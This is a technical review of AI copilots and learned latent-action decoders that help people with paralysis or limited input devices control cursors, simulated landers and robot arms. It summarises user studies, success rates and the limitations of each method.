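Three people without motor impairments and one man with paralysed legs tested the system. The copilots improved the paralysed participant's performance almost fourfold, according to Scimex's *AI could help brain-computer interfaces assist people with paralysis*. In the single-block task, he succeeded in 10 of 32 trials with the copilot and none of 32 without it, while the other three succeeded in 63 of 80 with it and 25 of 80 without it, according to the supplement to the published version, *Brain–computer interface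 control with artificial intelligence copilots* (2025). UCLA Samueli's *AI Co-Pilot Boosts Noninvasive Brain-Computer Interface by Interpreting User Intent* (2025) reports that the paralysed man also moved four blocks in about six and a half minutes with the copilot, a task he could not complete without it.

In some of his early trials, the arm acted only on the object that scored highest on a combination of distance and direction of movement. It once picked up the wrong block, and it twice failed to put a block down on a cross it had reached. These errors are typical of goal inference, and the researchers removed the score. The editorial *Brain-Computer Interfaces (BCIs) for daily activities* describes a system for several users and several robots that also combines shared control with inference of the user's intent.

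### Pilots unlike those in training

A person would have to fly for a very long time to train a copilot from scratch. Schaff and Walter instead used simulated pilots for all 100 million time steps, which meant the copilot could learn to correct mistakes that real users do not make. They compared three kinds of training pilot in a simulated drone task. Two were laggy and noisy versions of a competent pilot, and the third imitated recordings of 14 novices. The table shows how often each pilot reached the target, then how often it crashed.

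| Copilot trained with | Laggy pilot | Noisy pilot | Imitation pilot |
|---|---|---|---|
| No copilot | 67.6% / 23.4% | 77.2% / 21.2% | 1.8% / 90.0% |
| Laggy pilot | 6.0% / 0.8% | 0.8% / 7.5% | 0.5% / 18.3% |
| Noisy pilot | 70.0% / 20.2% | 91.7% / 0.2% | 0.4% / 75.8% |
| Imitation pilot | 68.6% / 20.0% | 86.8% / 0.2% | 0.3% / 0.1% |

Only the copilot trained with imitations of people stopped the imitation pilot from crashing, so Schaff and Walter used this kind of copilot in their studies with people. Even with this copilot, the imitation pilot hardly ever reached the target. In the lander game, Schaff and Walter also tried training one copilot with all three kinds of pilot, but the imitation pilot then crashed much more often.

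Reddy and colleagues found a similar effect for some pilots. The sensor pilot landed in 46% of flights with a copilot trained for it and in none with a copilot trained for the laggy pilot. (The sensor pilot's rate in the first experiment was only 6%, perhaps because the researchers had since adjusted the feedback to suit this pilot.) But the laggy pilot landed in 31% of flights with its own copilot and in 29% with one trained without any pilot, a difference well within the margin of error for 100 flights. The copilot trained without a pilot had never learned what commands mean, but it steadied the lander while the α rule let the pilot choose the direction. Information about the goal can therefore enter through the control rule even if the network has learned nothing about intent.

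Further training with each user, the obvious remedy, can make a system useless to anyone else. Gao and colleagues tested X2T on recorded handwriting with simulated feedback. The system trained on one writer recognised 99.5% of that person's characters, but at most 3.3% of the characters written by any of three others. This matters little for a personal device, but a shared wheelchair or robot arm would need a way to identify the current user.

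### Commands that look like mistakes

The copilot trained with the laggy drone pilot reduced that pilot's crashes from 23.4% to 0.8%, but also reduced its successes from 67.6% to 6.0%. It held the drone so steady that the pilot could seldom reach the target. Real users had a milder version of this problem with the copilot trained on imitations of people. Of the 16 people who flew the simulated drone, 11 crashed significantly less often with the copilot, but only seven reached the target significantly more often. Users commonly said that it overrode their commands to steady the drone, and more flights ran out of time.

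A copilot can also reject a command because most people who give it are making a mistake. Suppose 95% of the pilots in the training data who steer hard to one side near the ground do it by accident, and 5% do it to avoid a rock. If obeying loses 100 points in the first case and gains 100 in the second, it loses 90 points on average, so the copilot will reject the command even from a pilot who always means it. Rejecting the command also prevents the copilot from collecting data on the results of obeying, which could correct it.

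The designer can raise α, but this also lets more mistakes through. In simulations, the best value was 0 for the sensor pilot and about 0.5 for the laggy and noisy pilots, so no single setting suits everyone. Another remedy is to give users a clear way to say what they mean. In the lander study, a player who pressed nothing might have wanted the engines off or been leaving the decision to the copilot. Reddy and colleagues added a separate key for "do nothing", which the copilot treated like any other command.

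### Losing the link between command and effect

People steer by watching what their last command did. If the copilot keeps doing something else, they cannot tell a bad command from an ignored one, and their commands give the copilot less information. Reddy and colleagues designed the α rule partly to prevent this, but they did not test users with a copilot that always took the best action. The argument is plausible, and the lander players' complaint about inconsistency fits it. *Semi-Autonomous Robotic Arm Reaching With Hybrid Gaze–Brain Machine Interface* also cites earlier work in which users preferred more control, even though a highly autonomous system can perform better.

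Users also adapt to the system as it adapts to them. When Gao and colleagues replayed gaze images recorded with the unchanging interface, X2T learned less well than it did from images recorded while people were using X2T. The unchanging interface was also less accurate than X2T on the X2T images. People had apparently learned to look at the screen in ways that suited the system they were using.

This adaptation makes a small test of X2T with a brain implant harder to interpret. X2T chose the right action 60.7% of the time for the test's only participant, compared with 46.3% for an older interface. But the older interface was given signals that the participant had produced while using X2T, so the comparison may exaggerate the difference.

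If a copilot changes too quickly, it can undo what the user has just learned. Reddy and colleagues updated the lander copilot's network only between flights because updates during a flight made the controls lag. This also means that the copilot responds in the same way throughout each flight.

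## Copilots trained without a task reward

A copilot that learns from a task reward needs a person or program to judge each attempt, which is often impractical outside a laboratory. Researchers have tried two substitutes: expert demonstrations, which show the copilot what competent actions look like, and the statistical link between the user's commands and their effects, which a program can measure without knowing what the user wants.

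### Removing noise from the user's action

In *To the Noise and Back*, Yoneda, Sun and colleagues (2023) built a copilot from a diffusion model, a type of neural network best known for generating images. They add random noise to actions recorded from experts and train the network to predict the noise from the noisy action and the state. The experts pursue many goals, but the researchers delete the goal from each recorded state, so the network learns what experts do in a given state across all their goals. To produce a new expert-like action, the network starts from pure noise and removes the noise it predicts a little at a time.

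An action produced this way would have nothing to do with the user. The copilot therefore starts from the user's action a and adds only some noise:

noisy action = √r × a + √(1 − r) × ε,

where ε is a random number from the standard normal distribution. At r = 1 the action is unchanged, and at r = 0 only noise is left. The network then removes the noise, and the system executes the result. The full schedule has 50 steps. The designer chooses the fraction γ of them to use, and a higher γ means a lower r.

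Suppose the action is a steering command between −1 (left) and 1 (right). In one state, the experts' commands follow a normal distribution around 0 with a standard deviation of 0.5, and the user steers fully right. In another state, experts steer fully left half the time and fully right the other half, because they are heading for different landing pads, and the user steers gently right, at 0.5. A perfectly trained model would give these results:

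| r | Experts near 0, user at 1: average result | Experts at −1 or 1, user at 0.5: chance of steering right |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.69 | 92% |
| 0.5 | 0.20 | 65% |
| 0.1 | 0.03 | 53% |

In the first state, more noise pulls the action closer to the experts' average. In the second, the action is always one an expert would take, but it is wrong more often as noise increases. The pull in the first state is stronger when the experts vary less. At r = 0.5, the user's command keeps a fifth of its effect there, but would keep only a hundredth if the experts' standard deviation were 0.1.

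Yoneda and colleagues tested the copilot on four simulated tasks. In the simplest, a point moves to one of two corners. The others were *Lunar Lander*, a variant called *Lunar Reacher* in which the spacecraft must reach a point in the air, and a task in which a robot arm pushes a block into one of two zones. They set γ to 0.4 for the spacecraft tasks and 0.2 for the block task. The table gives success rates without and with the copilot.

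| Simulated pilot | Lunar Lander | Lunar Reacher | Block pushing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noisy | 20.7% → 68.0% | 14.3% → 45.3% | 62.3% → 75.7% |
| Laggy | 21.3% → 75.0% | 30.7% → 55.3% | 42.0% → 74.3% |
| Does nothing | 0% → 27.0% | 0% → 19.7% | 0% → 40.7% |
| Expert | 77.7% → 78.7% | 49.3% → 55.0% | 99.0% → 94.7% |

The copilot also introduced errors in the block task. The noisy and laggy pilots almost never pushed the block into the wrong zone on their own, but they did so in about 4% of trials with the copilot. When the copilot was paired with a pilot that did nothing, the block ended up in the wrong zone in 53% of trials. As γ approached 1, the copilot chose between the two zones roughly at random.

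Seventeen people then played both spacecraft games, with ten test flights per condition. With the copilot, their success rate rose from 1.8% to 32.4% in *Lunar Lander* and from 17.1% to 34.7% in *Lunar Reacher*. The simulated pilot that did nothing succeeded in 27% of its assisted *Lunar Lander* flights, so much of the gain there could come from the copilot landing safely in a place that sometimes happens to be the right one. *Lunar Reacher* is better evidence that the copilot carried out what people intended, since the passive pilot succeeded in only 20% of its assisted flights there.

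In a test with a real robot arm, 14 people placed a ring on one of two posts. The copilot raised their success rate from 89% to 100% and cut the average attempt from 209 steps to 144. They rated it above direct control on every quality except responsiveness. Yoneda and colleagues suspect that people felt overruled when they steered away from both posts and the copilot corrected them strongly.

*FlashBack* (Sun, Ji and colleagues, 2025) removes the randomness. Its copilot treats the user's action as an already noisy expert action, and a second network converts it into a clean one in a single step. In the example with two pads, an ideal model of this kind would turn any command to the right of centre into a full turn to the right. In *Lunar Lander*, the laggy pilot succeeded in 88% of flights with the new copilot and 76% with the older kind, while the noisy pilot succeeded in 85% with the new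 copilot and 56% with the older kind. The new copilot was also about ten times as fast. But a pilot whose commands were always too weak did better with the older kind (93% against 80%).

### Actions missing from the demonstrations

Yoneda and colleagues assume that whatever the user wants to do appears in the demonstrations. Suppose the user in the first state steers fully right to avoid a rock that was not there when the experts flew. At r = 0.5, the copilot reduces the command to 0.2 on average, just as it would for a slip of the hand. The user cannot compensate, because getting an average of 1 would take a command of 5, and the stick stops at 1. Joystick decoders that learn from demonstrations similarly depend on what the demonstrations cover.

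The demonstrations can also depend indirectly on the task reward. For both spacecraft games and the block task, the experts were reinforcement-learning agents that had access to the goal, and the researchers discarded their failed attempts. People can provide the demonstrations instead. For a real peg-insertion task, Sun and colleagues had two operators record 180 demonstrations in an hour. Choosing a good γ also requires some measure of success.

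*Efficient and Reliable Teleoperation through Real-to-Sim-to-Real Shared Autonomy* raises the broader objection that a competent autonomous expert is often the hardest part to obtain, and that once one exists, remote control is seldom the bottleneck. This is fair for tasks with one obvious goal, such as threading a nut, but when there are several possible landing pads, even an expert that lands perfectly needs a person to choose one.

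Newer systems start from a pretrained vision-language-action model, a network that turns images and instructions into robot movements. *SAPS* (2026) blends such a model's actions with the user's. Fourteen people tested it in simulation, and 13 of them also used it on a real robot. In both settings, they succeeded more often than the model did alone. On the real robot, they also succeeded more often than they did by direct control. *Assistron* (2026) takes both spoken commands and joystick input. When people rearranged objects to match a picture, it halved the time they spent actively steering.

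A study by Fu and colleagues was less favourable to SAPS. Eight of the 12 participants ranked it last, and users said it "often resisted their inputs". The ranking needs independent confirmation because Fu and colleagues were comparing SAPS with their own goal-inferring method, but users of the diffusion copilot made a similar complaint.

### Intervening only when every goal agrees

One response is to leave the user's command alone unless it is bad for any goal the user might have. McMahan, Peng and colleagues (2024), in *Shared Autonomy with IDA*, call this Interventional Diffusion Assistance. Let Q(s, a | g) be the total reward that an expert with goal g could expect after action a in state s. For the user's action u and the diffusion copilot's action c, the system computes

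A = average over all goals g of sign[Q(s, c | g) − Q(s, u | g)],

and executes c only if A = 1.

Suppose there are three landing pads, and the copilot's action is worth 60 points for each pad. If the user's command is worth 80 points for the left pad, 40 for the middle one and 10 for the right one, A is 1/3 and the lander follows the user's command. If the user is about to tip the lander over, and the command is worth 20, 15 and 10 points respectively, A is 1 and the copilot's action replaces the command.

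McMahan and colleagues call the test goal-agnostic because it never estimates which goal the user has. Although the copilot is trained without a task reward, the test needs a set of goals, and its Q-values come from an expert that was given the goal and trained with a task reward.

Since any one goal can block an intervention, the copilot's interventions depend on which goals are in the set, not on how likely each goal is. Adding a goal can only make the copilot intervene less. If a goal is missing, the copilot may override a command that makes sense only for that goal. When the real set is unknown, McMahan and colleagues substitute "faux goals", a uniform sample of possible next positions.

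One experiment used a simulated two-jointed arm whose targets could appear anywhere. An expert pilot hit 18.8 targets a minute alone and none with the ordinary diffusion copilot, apparently because the copilot could not infer the exact target from the pilot's commands. With the intervention test added to the copilot, the expert again hit 18.8. A noisy pilot's rate rose from 1.6 to 3.3 targets a minute with the intervention test, or to 2.9 when the test used faux goals.

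Eight people with no experience of *Lunar Lander* then played 90 games in each condition, with nine possible landing sites.

| | Landed at the goal | Crashed | Landed elsewhere | Ran out of time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alone | 14.0% | 85.8% | 0.2% | 0.0% |
| Ordinary diffusion copilot | 68.2% | 3.6% | 14.4% | 13.8% |
| With the intervention test | 91.7% | 8.2% | 0.0% | 0.1% |

The test more than doubled the ordinary copilot's crash rate but almost eliminated wrong landings and timeouts. Players felt that their inputs affected the flight about as much as when they flew alone. This is strong evidence for intervening selectively in a game where all goals share the same dangers. The evidence is weaker for tasks in which a mistake for one goal is the right move for another, because the copilot would rarely intervene.

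McMahan and colleagues also offer a guarantee that the system does no worse than the user when the user is nearly perfect, and no worse than the copilot when the user is very poor. The proof of the second part assumes that a command that is terrible for the user's goal is worse than the copilot's command for every goal. A player who confuses two pads and flies expertly to the wrong one breaks this assumption, and the copilot would not step in. The Q-values are also calculated as if an expert takes over after the current action, so the test may allow a fast descent that an expert could stop but a novice could not.

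### Learning from the link between commands and effects

Demonstrations are hard to collect if nobody knows how the user's signals should map to actions, as with a new brain implant. Reddy, Levine and Dragan (2022), in *First Contact*, train the interface to maximise the mutual information between the user's command x and the change from state s to the next state s′. This objective has two parts:

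I(x; (s, s′)) = I(s; x) + I(x; s′ | s).

The second part is the user's effective empowerment over a single step. As with the randomly reassigned keys earlier, it cannot detect an unintuitive interface, so Reddy and colleagues added the first part. They assume that people's commands are less random when an interface is intuitive, and so should be easier to predict from the state.

The two parts partly cancel, however. Suppose four keys move a cursor in four directions, and a user spends equal time in four places that each call for a different direction. If the user knows the keys, the place determines which one they press, so the first part is 2 bits and the second is zero. If someone scrambles the keys and the confused user presses them at random, the first part is zero and the second is 2 bits, so the total is still 2 bits. The randomness of commands in a given state, H(x | s), lowers the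 first part and raises the second by the same amount. The sum is higher when the user gives a wide range of commands with distinguishable effects, but confusion does not directly lower it.

To test whether the score works in practice, Reddy and colleagues first applied it to 540,000 recorded time steps from earlier user studies of typing by gaze, a simulated robot arm and *Lunar Lander*. The average rank correlation between the score and users' actual task reward was 0.43. In each of the five data sets, users did best with the interface that had the highest average score, although each set compared only a few conditions.

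In the data from the 2018 reinforcement-learning copilot for *Lunar Lander*, the correlation was at first strongly negative. That copilot prevents crashes by ignoring many commands, so it reduces the player's influence on the next state but increases their influence on where the flight ends. The correlation became positive when the researchers used the final state instead of the next one. They discovered this by looking at the true rewards, which the method is supposed to do without. They acknowledge that a designer must know in advance how far ahead users want their commands to take effect. For the lander recordings, they also measured only horizontal position, which suits a game about landing between two flags.

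### Conventions between user and interface

Twelve people then used a mouse whose direction the interface rotated by an unknown angle. After every ten attempts to reach a target, the program computed the score and chose a new angle. In less than 30 minutes, it found rotations much better than random ones, and the score correlated strongly with performance (0.87). Every rotation gives each command its own effect, so the formula alone does not explain this success. One possible reason is that users with a confusing rotation got stuck at the edge of the screen, where many commands have the same result. Another is that a small, briefly trained network estimated the score, and orderly behaviour may be easier to fit.

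For some users the program settled on no rotation, and for others on a rotation of about 180 degrees, which moves the cursor in the opposite direction to the mouse. People can learn this, and two participants found it easier than a 90-degree rotation, but nobody would choose it over an ordinary mouse. Participants agreed that the adaptive system had improved over time (5.83 out of 7, against 3.33 for the random interfaces), but their ratings of feeling in control did not differ significantly.

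*First Contact* also reports a test in which its first author played *Lunar Lander* with hand gestures. After 200 games he could usually avoid crashing and occasionally landed. The final interface could not fire the left thruster without the main engine, but he found a way to descend by alternating between gestures. This is weak evidence that other people could do the same, because he was the only player and an expert who knew how the method works.

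A poor convention like the backwards mouse can persist because each side has adapted to the other. Suppose a user and an interface score 10 points if both treat right as right, 8 if both reverse it, and nothing if they disagree. Once both reverse it, neither can gain by changing alone, a situation called a Nash equilibrium. *Human Machine Co-Adaptation Model and Its Convergence Analysis* (Su, Li and colleagues, 2025) derives conditions under which a patient and a rehabilitation robot have only one equilibrium, and proposes learning rules that make the best one more likely if there are several. Such rules need a measure that ranks the conventions, but mutual information may rate the ordinary and the backwards mouse the same.

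A designer who wants to guide people towards a better convention also has to predict how they will adapt. In *On the Identifiability of User Adaptation in Co-Adaptive Neural Interfaces*, Waggoner (2026) examines experiments in which people and a decoder of muscle signals learned together. He shows that such data reveal how the combined system changes but generally do not uniquely identify how the person adapts. *From Neurons to Conversation* (2026), a review of speech interfaces, warns that although mutual adaptation can speed up learning, it can also create unstable feedback loops and makes it hard to tell whether the user or the decoder has improved.

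A stable system that keeps getting faster may still be adapting in a way that favours convenient signals over the user's lasting goals, which *Slow-Fast Brain-Computer Interfaces* (2026) calls "neuroadaptive overfitting". For example, an interface might learn to finish a patient's sentences with stock phrases because the patient accepts them to save effort. Commands and effects would then match closely, even though the patient was saying less and less of what they meant.

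## Learned latent actions for robot control

The copilots described so far correct or replace a user's command. With a joystick and a robot arm, the user often cannot give the right command because the stick has too few axes. *Giving Sense to Inputs* (2025) lists mode switching and fixed mappings as typical remedies. *Learning Latent Actions to Control Assistive Robots* (Losey, Jeon and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of someone who wants a bite of tofu. After positioning the fork in the mode for horizontal movement, the user has to switch modes four times, even without making any mistakes: to tilt the fork for the cut, push it down, turn it upright and spear the piece.

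In *Controlling Assistive Robots with Learned Latent Actions* (2019), Losey, Srinivasan and colleagues proposed replacing the modes with a mapping that the robot learns from demonstrations. One joystick axis might then move a cup parallel to the table while the other tilts it to pour. They call the joystick's two values a latent action, and a learned function, the decoder, turns them into a full motion of the arm.

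In research on video world models, which predict how a scene will change, "latent action" has a different meaning: a code that a network infers from successive frames to represent what changed between them. Other researchers use latent actions to train robots that act on their own. *What Matters for Latent Actions in Robot Learning* (2026) finds that 32 dimensions work best overall for this purpose, far too many for a person to control with a joystick.

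### Training the decoder

First, someone guides the arm by hand through tasks such as reaching, pouring and stirring. At every step, the program records the arm's state s and its motion a, the velocity of each joint. A caregiver can give these demonstrations, or users can record their own using ordinary mode switching.

The program then trains an autoencoder, a pair of networks with a narrow connection between them. The encoder compresses a motion of seven numbers into a latent action z of two. The decoder φ receives z and the current state, and tries to reproduce the original motion. Training minimises

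L = ‖a − φ(z, s)‖² + λ KL[N(μ, σ) ‖ N(0, 1)].

The first term is the squared difference between the demonstrated and reproduced motions. A model trained on this term alone is a conditional autoencoder, so called because its decoder also takes the state as an input. Adding the second term makes it a conditional variational autoencoder. Its encoder assigns each motion a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ instead of a single point, and training draws z from that distribution. This encourages the decoder to give similar motions for nearby joystick positions.

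The second term measures how far the distribution is from a standard normal one. For one axis it equals ½(μ² + σ² − 1 − ln σ²), which is 0.17 for a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.8, but 6.3 for a mean of 3 and a standard deviation of 0.1. It therefore discourages the encoder from mapping a motion to a tiny region far from the stick's centre. If λ is too large, every motion gets the same distribution and the joystick has no effect, so Losey and colleagues kept λ below 1. The joystick can also lose its effect in states where every demonstrator did the same thing, because the decoder can reproduce that motion from the state alone, wherever the user pushes the stick.

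Training does not determine which way the axes point, since flipping or swapping them leaves the loss unchanged. The designer aligns them by hand, for example so that pushing the stick up tilts the cup and pushing it down straightens it. The program then takes the joystick position as z, and the arm carries out φ(z, s). The method needs no goal set, goal estimate or task reward, although the demonstrations carry information about goals.

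### Controllability, consistency and scaling

Losey and colleagues define three properties a usable decoder should have. In the formulas, T(s, a) is the state that follows when the arm makes motion a in state s.

Controllability means that the user can get from any demonstrated state to any other. For every pair of demonstrated states sᵢ and sⱼ, there must be a sequence of latent actions z₀, …, z_{K−1} such that

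s₀ = sᵢ, s_{k+1} = T(s_k, φ(z_k, s_k)) and s_K = sⱼ.

A decoder that can lower a cup but not raise it violates this, because the user cannot put the cup back on the shelf.

Consistency means that the same input has similar effects in nearby states:

d(T(s₁, φ(z, s₁)), T(s₂, φ(z, s₂))) < ε whenever ‖s₁ − s₂‖ < δ,

where d is a measure of distance that suits the task. Suppose that pushing the stick right moves the hand 1 cm to the right when it is 20 cm along a shelf, but 1 cm to the left when it is 20.1 cm along. The hand ends up at 21 cm in one case and 19.1 cm in the other, although the starting points were only a millimetre apart. The definition asks only that some positive ε and δ exist, and any arm with a limited reach meets it if ε is large enough. The designer therefore has to choose tolerances that make sense for the task.

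Scaling means that larger inputs cause larger movements:

‖s − T(s, φ(z, s))‖ → ∞ as ‖z‖ → ∞.

A decoder violates this property if a slight tilt of the stick empties the glass and a full tilt pours only a few drops. No real arm can satisfy the formula literally, because its joints have a top speed. In practice, the movement only needs to grow with the push within the stick's range. The 2021 version adds a fourth property, that the decoder's output should depend on the situation, and the simulations suggest that this property matters most.

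### Simulated arms

Losey and colleagues compared five models on simulated five-joint arms, using 10,000 recorded steps per task. The simplest was principal component analysis, which finds the combination of joint movements that varies most in the demonstrations and uses it in every state. The other four were autoencoders, which differed in whether they included the variational term and whether the decoder took the state as an input.

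In the sine task, the hand had to follow a wave-shaped curve with a one-axis input. In another task, two arms held a box and rotated it about a point. The table gives each model's errors as a percentage of the error with principal component analysis. "Motion" is the error in reproducing demonstrated motions. "Target" is the error left after the program chose the best inputs for reaching a target.

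| Model | Sine: motion | Sine: target | Box: motion | Box: target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autoencoder | 98.0% | 104% | 28.7% | 56.8% |
| Variational autoencoder | 100% | 106% | 38.0% | 71.5% |
| Conditional autoencoder | 1.4% | 5.6% | 0.65% | 5.4% |
| Conditional variational autoencoder | 3.7% | 11.1% | 0.84% | 5.9% |

Giving the decoder the arm's state made by far the largest difference. Moving right along a wave sometimes means going up and sometimes going down, and the decoder cannot determine which from a single number unless it also receives the arm's position. Principal component analysis had the most regular relationship between input and movement in the sine task (R² = 0.99, against 0.94 and 0.95 for the models conditioned on state), but it could hardly reach the targets.

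The results give less support to the variational term. The conditional autoencoder without it had lower errors in both tasks, and the two conditional models were about equally consistent. In a third task, the hand moved along and between circles, and the directions controlled by the two input axes were 72 degrees apart without the term and 74 degrees apart with it, where 90 would be ideal. The term may help more with small sets of human demonstrations, but the simulations did not test this.

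### People reaching for food and cooking

In the first user study, ten people used a joystick to position a fork above one of three pieces of food. The decoder had learned from existing recordings of 24 other people doing the same task with various amounts of goal-inferring assistance. With latent actions, participants reached the right piece in 44 of 50 trials, a higher rate than with any assisted method in the recordings. They also took less time, used the joystick less and moved the arm a shorter distance than people using the best of those methods.

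Different people used the two kinds of system on different occasions, so the comparison is not a controlled experiment. The statistical tests also treated 160 trials as independent, although each participant contributed several. The reduction in path length is probably real (t = 9.39), but the differences in time and joystick use are less certain (t = 2.95 and 2.49).

The second study was better controlled, because all 11 participants used both methods. They used the robot to make a mock apple pie by fetching eggs, flour and an apple, adding them to a bowl and stirring. In the comparison method, they steered the robot's hand directly with two joysticks and a button that switched between moving and turning it. The decoder for latent actions had learned from less than seven minutes of demonstrations of reaching, pouring and stirring. Participants finished sooner and used the joystick less with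 latent actions (p < 0.001 for both), even though they had only one joystick. They also rated latent actions as easier and the arm's movement as more natural.

But participants did not clearly prefer latent actions, and commented that they enjoyed the greater freedom of direct control. It is reasonable to value that freedom, because the decoder makes a few tasks easy by removing most of the arm's other movements.

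Losey and colleagues later tested latent actions with two men, aged 28 and 42, who had used assistive arms for three and two years. Because of the COVID-19 pandemic, the men controlled the robot from home over a video link. Making a dessert took each man more than five minutes with direct control and less than two with latent actions. One said he was unsure at first what the joystick directions meant, but after a minute or two the control was "really, really intuitive". The system also inferred the user's goal and helped with it, so the test does not show how much of the gain came from the decoder.

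### Motions the user cannot command

In any given state, the decoder maps each joystick position to one motion. The joystick has two dimensions, so the motions it can produce form at most a two-dimensional surface within the arm's space of possible motions, which has six or more dimensions. If the motion the user wants is not on this surface, no joystick position will produce it.

The user may still get there in several steps. A driver also has only two controls, steering and speed. The car cannot move sideways, but the driver can reach a parking space beside it by driving back and forth, because the directions in which the car can move change as it turns. Whether this works for a robot arm depends on how the decoder's surface changes from state to state, which in turn depends on the demonstrations.

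Suppose, for simplicity, that a motion has three parts, namely the hand's speed to the right, its speed forward and the rate at which it tilts a cup. The demonstrations show only reaching, always with the cup upright. A decoder that has learned them perfectly is

φ(z, s) = (z₁, z₂, 0).

Now the user wants to pour, which requires the motion (0, 0, 1). The squared distance between this and the decoder's output is z₁² + z₂² + 1, which is smallest when z₁ and z₂ are both zero. The user therefore gets closest to the pouring motion by leaving the joystick alone. Taking several steps doesn't help, because none of them tilts the cup.

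Demonstrations of pouring solve the problem if the state shows which motions the user needs. The decoder can stay unchanged away from the bowl and become (z₁, 0, z₂) next to it, so that the second axis pours instead of moving the hand forward. The user can then no longer move the hand forward next to the bowl. If the demonstrations include all three movements in the same state, a linear decoder must leave one out, and minimising the squared error leaves out the one that varies least. With variances of 4, 2 and 1, this omission loses only a seventh of the total variance. But variance is a poor measure of importance, since a slight tilt of a fork can determine whether the food stays on it.

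A single input axis can be enough when the user has little to decide. In a demonstration with one participant, Losey and colleagues trained a single-axis decoder on reaches to a drill's base, handle or bit. The decoder generated the reaching motion, and the user pushed left or right to choose where to grasp.

When a motion is missing from a latent action decoder, the user may have no command that produces it. This differs from a wrong goal estimate, where the assistant moves the arm towards the wrong goal but the user can often push back. The diffusion copilots of Yoneda and colleagues pull an unusual command towards what experts did, but the user can still give the command.

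In practice, decoders can also behave erratically in states the demonstrations did not cover. One participant in the cooking study accidentally turned the arm upside down while trying to pour flour and could not bring it back. Controllability did not prevent this because it only guarantees a route between demonstrated states.

Losey and colleagues suggest letting the user return to ordinary mode switching for a new task, recording what the user does and retraining the decoder on that data. Mode switching makes every motion available again but is as inconvenient as before. They acknowledge that it is hard to know when the decoder has enough data on the new task, and that retraining may make it worse at motions it had already learned.

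*Learning Latent Actions without Human Demonstrations* (2021) trains the decoder without demonstrations, using varied motions that involve nearby objects, such as opening a drawer. These motions may not be the ones a user expects. *LAMS* (2025) quotes a user study of a method designed to need few demonstrations, in which "users were confused when the unsupervised robot learned unexpected behaviors".

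### Axes that match the user's expectations

Even when the decoder can produce the right motion, users may not know which way to push the joystick. In *Learning User-Preferred Mappings for Intuitive Robot Control*, Li, Losey and colleagues (2020) leave the decoder unchanged and train a second network f, which turns the user's joystick input h into a latent action z = f(h, s). Before the task, the robot shows the user some motions, and the user gives the joystick input they would expect to produce each one.

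Few users would label hundreds of motions, so training also uses unlabelled ones and rewards the network for following three rules. Half as large a push should move the hand half as far, the opposite push should bring it back, and the same push should have similar effects in nearby states. With ten labels from a simulated user, networks trained with any one of these rules did about twice as well as a network trained on the labels alone. With all three rules, the network did nearly as well as one trained on 1,000 labels.

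Ten volunteers then used a real arm to steer around an obstacle, to pour, and to reach for a cup and pour from it. They labelled 7, 10 and 30 motions for the three tasks, respectively. They preferred the personalised axes to the original ones, and with them they finished sooner and spent less time undoing their own movements.

A network trained on the labels without the three rules sometimes made control worse. Some participants could not finish the obstacle task with it, because no joystick input moved the arm in the direction they wanted. The second network can only produce motions the decoder offers, and if it maps several pushes to the same latent action, the user has even fewer motions available. The rule about opposite pushes is also limited, because reversing the arm's motion can turn the cup upright again but cannot recover spilled water.

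### New objects and ambiguous commands

A decoder that receives only the arm's joint angles cannot distinguish a cup from a knife, and in early systems designers entered object positions by hand. Karamcheti, Zhai and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Visually Guided Latent Actions for Assistive Teleoperation*, added a camera and an object detector to give the decoder each object's identity and position. The detector needed only 75 to 100 labelled images, and the decoder at most ten demonstrations per object. In a user study with a real arm, people succeeded more often with this system than with the alternatives and found it more natural.

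Each object in this work had exactly one task. A tin of meat, for example, had to go south and a Rubik's Cube south-east. The type of object therefore identified the user's goal for the decoder, so the list of objects largely served as a goal set. If a user had wanted to push the tin north, the decoder would still have been trained to push it south. New objects also require new labelled images, even if the decoder can reuse a motion learned with other objects. In the simulations, the camera took one picture at the start of each attempt, so the decoder would have kept using the old position if something had moved the object.

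Vision alone cannot always show what the user wants. Someone who pushes the joystick forward next to a full cup may want to lift it or pour from it. A related system, LILA (language-informed latent actions), also gives the decoder an instruction in ordinary language. The same joystick can then control the cup's tilt if the instruction is to pour, or the grasp if the instruction is to pick up the cup. The user in effect states the goal, so the system does not have to infer it from the joystick. The instruction helps only if the decoder has learned the motions that the task requires.

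### Detecting unreliable motions

A decoder produces a motion for every input, even inputs unlike any in its training data. Zhao, Simmons and colleagues (2024), in *Conformalized Teleoperation*, trained a decoder that also predicts a range for each joint's velocity. The ranges were meant to contain the user's intended motion 90% of the time. In one test, the decoder was trained on 14 demonstrations of grasping a cup, half by the handle and half by the lip. For a user who always chose the lip, its ranges contained the intended motion only 52.7% of the time.

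Their correction compares each range with the motion the user really intended, then widens or narrows the later ranges. It does this through a permitted error rate α, which starts at 0.1 and changes after every step:

α_{t+1} = α_t + 0.005 × (0.1 − err_t),

where err_t is 1 if the range missed the intended motion and 0 if it did not. A miss lowers α by 0.0045, which widens the ranges, and a hit raises it by 0.0005. The changes cancel out when there are nine hits for every miss, which is the intended 90%. With the correction, the ranges contained the intended motion 92.6% of the time in the cup test. In another test, with a user who took very roundabout paths, the figure rose from 68.8% to 90.2%.

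Researchers played the users in both tests, and the program replayed their recorded movements. Three other people watched a recorded motion and gave the joystick input they would have used at each step. For these people, the uncorrected ranges contained the right motion less than 10% of the time. The correction raised this figure, but it stayed below 90%. The recording had only 35 steps, and the method's guarantee applies over the long run. After T steps, the gap between the actual and intended error rates is at most 181/T, so guaranteeing a gap of ten percentage points or less takes about 1,800 steps.

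The correction also requires knowing which motion the user intended. An arm in someone's home cannot observe this, so the user would have to label motions in advance and then keep using the joystick in much the same way. The arm could stop or ask a question when a range is wide, but Zhao and colleagues did not test either response. A range may be wide because people want different things or because the demonstrators moved imprecisely, and their method cannot distinguish the two. Asking "handle or lip?" would help only in the first case.

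### Recent alternatives

Some later work keeps the learned space but changes the input. *From Human Hands to Robotic Limbs* (2025) trains a variational autoencoder on the positions of a seven-joint robot arm, and the user steers the robot by moving their own arm. Arm movements provide much more information than a joystick, but many people who need an assistive arm cannot make them.

*LAMS* returns to mode switching but has a language model choose the mode. It criticizes latent actions because they usually need many expert demonstrations and sometimes labels from users. Twenty minutes of demonstrations were enough for the tasks that Losey and colleagues tested, so this criticism is stronger for a household where the arm must do dozens of different things. Automatic switching also keeps all the arm's movements available, although the user still controls only a few at a time.

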